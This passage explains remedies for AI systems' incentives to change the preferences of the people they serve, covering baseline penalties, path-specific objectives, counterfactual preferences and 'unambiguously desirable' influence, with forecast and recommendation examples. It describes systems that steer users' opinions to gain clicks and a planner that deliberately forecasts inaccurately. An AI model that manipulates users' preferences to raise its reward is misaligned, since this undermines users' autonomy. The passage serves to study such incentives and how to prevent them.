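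The penalty also needs a baseline, and a badly chosen one creates a new reason to steer. Suppose that customers' habits in the forecast example would stay at 0 without any forecast, and that a patient planner incurs a penalty of x² for moving them. The planner settles at a forecast of 1.33, while orders average 1.67. It now deliberately forecasts too low to keep habits closer to 0. Krueger and colleagues warn against confusing a system that has no reason to change people's preferences with one that has a reason to preserve them.

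Path-specific objectives are meant to remove a system's incentive to influence users. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' analysis, a recommendation can increase reward because the user likes it, or because it changes the user's opinions and so leads to more clicks later. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect. Carroll and colleagues (2024) classify the version that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022 as one that evaluates a system by the preferences people would have developed without it.

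This can make a forecaster less accurate. If the firm scores its forecasts against customers whose habits stay at 0, the best forecast is always 1, but deploying it moves habits to 1, and orders then average 1.5. If the firm instead uses customers' actual habits and ignores only its effect on them, this is the same as retraining. The forecast then settles at 2, where it is accurate but still influences customers.

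It is also difficult to estimate how someone's preferences would have developed without the system's influence. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in, but a random feed influences people too. Judging the system by a person's initial preferences avoids the estimate but can lock those preferences in. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the system but keeps getting few political articles because it relies on an outdated profile.

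All these remedies also restrict influence that people want. A collision warning is meant to prevent the collision it predicts, and a tutor or therapy chatbot that changed nobody would be useless. Formal structure alone may not distinguish good influence from bad, because Carroll and colleagues could retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seemed desirable.

The 2024 paper's own proposal allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that the system's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would permit a tutor whose pupils approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction, because his original preferences rank any exposure to conspiracy theories as worse than none.
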